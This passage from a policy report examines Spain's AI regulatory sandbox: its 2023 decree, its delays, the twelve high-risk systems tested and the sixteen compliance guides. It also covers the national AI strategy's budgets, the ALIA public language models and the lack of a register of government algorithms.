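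There is no known article or interview by Pascual on the sandbox or the strategy. Most of the public information comes from the ministry that ran the programme and had an interest in its success.

### How the sandbox worked

Spain's AI sandbox didn't relax any rules for participants, although the word "sandbox" usually suggests that a regulator does so during a test. The high-risk duties hadn't begun, so participants needed no exemption from them, and they still had to obey data protection law. *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios* (2026), a legal study, also covers Spain's sandboxes for financial technology, electricity and automated vehicles. In the financial one, a firm can test a service before it has the licence it would normally need.

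The rules are in BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023). A provider could apply if it was based in Spain, had a permanent establishment there, or belonged to a group led by an organisation in Spain. The decree also allowed for general-purpose systems, but *Primera convocatoria para sistemas de IA de alto riesgo* (2024), a briefing by the law firm ECIJA, describes a first call for high-risk systems only.

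Officials judged each application on criteria including the system's originality, social or commercial impact, explainability and maturity. Being a small company or start-up counted in an applicant's favour. Officials also wanted a range of sectors, so they did not necessarily choose the strongest systems.

The programme then had three phases. In the first, participants received training and advice on their obligations. In the second, they analysed and adapted their systems, and in the third they received support in complying with the Act. Technical advisers appointed by the secretariat of state answered questions throughout.

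Under the decree, providers assessed their own compliance, and the result counted only inside the sandbox, so completing the programme did not give a company an approved product. *Proposals for the AI regulatory sandbox in Spain*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, had recommended stricter measures, including third-party audits, an incident database and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Outside audits would have cost more, but they would have produced evidence that didn't depend on the companies' own assessments.

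### Thirty months late

The European Commission and the Spanish government presented the sandbox in Brussels on 27 June 2022. Tests were due to start that October, with results expected in the second half of 2023 and a budget of €4.3 million over three years, according to ESMARTCITY (2022). The tests did not begin until April 2025.

For the first year, the project had no legal basis. A draft decree was open to comment by May 2023, when the consumer federation CECU (2023) sent its remarks. The competition authority, the CNMC, also reviewed the draft and noted that Spain's recovery plan already promised rules for AI sandboxes. Companies could pre-register from October 2023, as ESMARTCITY (2023) reported, and the cabinet approved the decree a month later. The call for applications didn't open until December 2024, more than a year after pre-registration began.

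Part of this delay was sensible. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act in 2023, and a company that adapted its product to a draft might have had to do the work twice. By the time the tests started, participants could use the final text. But the negotiations don't explain the first missed date, because everyone knew in June 2022 that the law was unfinished, and the project's purpose was to prepare for it. They also don't explain why the call came six months after the EU adopted the Act.

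Applications closed on 30 January 2025. The government received 44 and, on 3 April, provisionally selected 12 systems, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025).

### The twelve systems

| Area | Provider | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Scores people's credit from their bank transactions |
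| Essential services | A Galician technology research centre | Processes transcripts of calls to the 112 emergency line |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks the age of customers at vending machines |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds on surveillance video |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs (InfoJobs) | Ranks applicants by how well their CVs match a vacancy |
| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with company projects |
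| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents involving vehicles and crowds in transport |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects data traffic in the remote management of electricity distribution |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions about their work instructions |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Helps to treat and prevent sleep problems, using wearable sensors |
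| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated phone calls |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of metabolic diseases such as diabetes |

The group is small but has a good mix of systems. Several could do serious harm, since a wrong credit score can keep someone from getting a loan and a missed detail in an emergency call can lead to a death. Others look less obviously risky. The Airbus assistant uses Google's Gemini model to find answers in a document, and whether that is high-risk presumably depends on what happens if an operator follows a wrong answer. The assistant is also a useful test of a common arrangement, in which a European company is responsible for a product built on an American model that it didn't train.

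The systems selected for the sandbox cover four of the eight high-risk areas listed in the AI Act, leaving out education, policing, migration and the courts. The sandbox therefore gives no help with questions about the last three, where public authorities have the most power over individuals and where Spain had the most trouble deciding who should supervise.

Eleven systems completed the programme, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The ministry's account of the closing event on 12 June 2026 doesn't identify the system that dropped out or explain why it did. A change of business plan would mean little, but if the provider left because it found the requirements impossible to meet, that would be one of the programme's most important results.

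The account also leaves out what the other eleven learned. It gives no figures for how many systems fell short at the start, which duties caused the most difficulty, or how much time and money compliance took. María González Veracruz, the secretary of state, told the participants that their experience showed it was possible to develop and use AI in safe and trustworthy settings. It may have shown that, but nobody outside the programme can check without results for the individual systems or at least totals for the group.

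Even full results would be weak evidence about Spanish companies in general, because these providers volunteered, were chosen through a process that favoured mature, well-documented systems, and had expert help. If the government spent the whole €4.3 million, it spent roughly €360,000 per selected system, although the money also paid for guides for everyone else. A small firm that has never heard of a conformity assessment is in a very different position. But the sandbox can show that some willing companies were able to work through the requirements in about a year with a lot of support.

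The sandbox is weaker evidence about the authorities. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, AESIA, the AEPD, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency all took part, so their officials have at least discussed real products together. But the secretariat of state ran the programme and AESIA only supported it. Advising willing companies is also quite different from an investigation, because participants had no reason to hide documents and officials didn't have to decide whether to order a product off the market.

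### The sixteen guides

The sandbox's main product is a set of 16 guides, which the secretariat of state and AESIA published in December 2025, six months before the programme closed. The first two introduce the AI Act. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a law firm that compiled the guides in English, guides 3 to 15 each cover one part of the work on a high-risk system, such as risk management, data governance, human oversight, cybersecurity or incident reporting. The last guide explains how to use checklists to identify the requirements a system doesn't yet meet and plan the remaining work.

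The guides provide practical detail that the Act lacks. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but a developer also needs to know what to measure and what to write down. Until the delayed European standards provide this detail, companies can use the Spanish guides for free, and AESIA says they will serve as a basis for the European Commission's own guides.

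The guides are not binding, and following them doesn't guarantee that a product complies. If the European standards turn out to differ from the guides, a company may have to redo part of its work. AESIA announced that it would revise the guides once the EU approved the Digital Omnibus, the package that very probably postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

The guides are less satisfactory as a record of the sandbox. AESIA's *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA*, the second in the series, clears up some of the most common doubts that came up during the pilot. It is the nearest thing to a published finding, because it shows where companies got confused. The examples throughout the series, however, are hypothetical systems. This protects the participants' trade secrets, but readers cannot tell which advice solved a real company's problem and which came from officials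 reading the law.

At the closing event, AESIA promised new calls under the AI governance bill. DLA Piper's *Spain government approves the draft organic law on the proper use* (2026) explains that the bill would have put the agency in charge of a national sandbox, which the AI Act requires every member state to have. The bill has since lapsed, and the 2023 decree, which could last at most three years, had expired by November 2026. The government could probably start again with another royal decree, because a voluntary programme doesn't need a law on fines.

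### The money and aims of the AI strategy

The sandbox was one part of a much larger policy. Spain published its first national AI strategy in December 2020, with €600 million of public investment for 2021 to 2023, according to ESMARTCITY (2020). The strategy aimed for inclusive, sustainable and citizen-centred AI. Gobierno de España's *Informe sobre los avances en la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), a progress report, puts more weight on the economy, calling the strategy fundamental to modernising the country's production.

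The cabinet approved a new version in May 2024, after chatbots had changed the public's idea of what AI could do. Gobierno de España's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024) sets out to speed up the development and spread of AI in Spain. Casadomo (2024) reports that it added €1,500 million to the earlier €600 million. The strategy has three parts:

- building up the foundations, such as supercomputers, language models and skilled people;
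- getting companies and public bodies to use AI, with attention to cybersecurity;
- making AI transparent, ethical and humanistic.

Under the third part of the strategy, AESIA is to be a centre for thinking about AI, a supervisor of its responsible use and an international point of reference. Only the supervisory role involves enforcement. The first role took shape in April 2026, nearly two years after the strategy, when the agency presented its ideas laboratory. At that event, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, the digital minister, Óscar López, said Spain wanted to be at the forefront of regulating AI and to stop it from causing a "retroceso civilizatorio", a step backwards for civilisation.

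The budgets suggest a different order of priorities. Even two years of AESIA's planned €5 million budget would be less than 1% of the strategy's €1,500 million. Some gap was inevitable because supercomputers cost much more than inspectors. Still, an extra €5 million would have doubled the supervisor's budget while barely changing the strategy's total.

### ALIA

The strategy's best-known project is ALIA, a family of public language models for Spanish and Spain's co-official languages, including Catalan, Basque and Galician. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trains them on its MareNostrum 5 machine. The center released the largest early model, ALIA-40b, in January 2025. It has 40 billion parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training. Anyone can download and use it, including commercially.

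The case for ALIA is partly cultural. Companies train most large models mainly on English text and include very little text in languages like Basque. Another argument is that a public administration that runs its own model doesn't have to send citizens' data to a foreign company or accept its prices. When the government launched ALIA, it announced two pilot uses, an internal chatbot for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure early.

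The leading commercial models are far more capable than ALIA and already write fluent Spanish, and ALIA is unlikely to catch up with them on a public budget. If the aim is a model good enough for routine administrative work in Galician, it doesn't have to match them, and its success depends on how many offices use it. By August 2026 the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública itself described the challenge of the coming years as turning Spain's capabilities into growth and better public services.

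ALIA fits the promise of transparent AI in one sense, because researchers can download and examine the model, which is impossible with most commercial rivals. But people dealing with the tax agency are more likely to ask whether a computer program chose their return for inspection, and they can't learn that from an open language model.

### No register of government algorithms

Spain has no national public register that would answer her question. In March 2025, ten months after the strategy promised transparency, La Marea argued that such a register should cover every algorithm in use, including old ones and those used in security and border control. It should also list systems the state has withdrawn, and be clear enough for anyone to understand. The magazine argued that border systems have the worst record of racial discrimination elsewhere, so leaving them out would defeat much of the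 register's purpose.

Lack of know-how is not a convincing excuse. *Guía práctica ¿Cómo abrir los algoritmos públicos?* (Calabuig, Cotino and colleagues, 2024), published a month after the cabinet approved the strategy, recommends how to set up registers. Lorenzo Cotino, who coordinated the guide, now heads the AEPD. The Valencia region had gone further in 2022, with a transparency law that requires its administration to publish a list of the algorithmic systems affecting its procedures and services.

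The AI Act will help a little by requiring public authorities to register in an EU database the high-risk systems they use. However, entries on policing, migration and borders go into a section closed to the public. Civio objected in Telos, Fundación Telefónica's magazine, that registering only high-risk systems leaves out many others that affect fundamental rights.

The inventory in the AI governance bill would have partly met that objection. DLA Piper notes that it would have covered all AI systems used in administrative proceedings, whatever their risk. With its exclusions and sparse entries, it fell well short of La Marea's other demands, but it would still have been better than the current lack of any list.

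The inventory might also have missed BOSCO, the program at the centre of Spain's best-known dispute about public algorithms. BOSCO checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio found that it was turning away some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The government refused, and Civio fought the case for years until the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in September 2025. BOSCO applies fixed rules that people wrote, so it probably isn't an "AI system" as the AI Act defines one. The register of algorithms that La Marea asked for would have included it.
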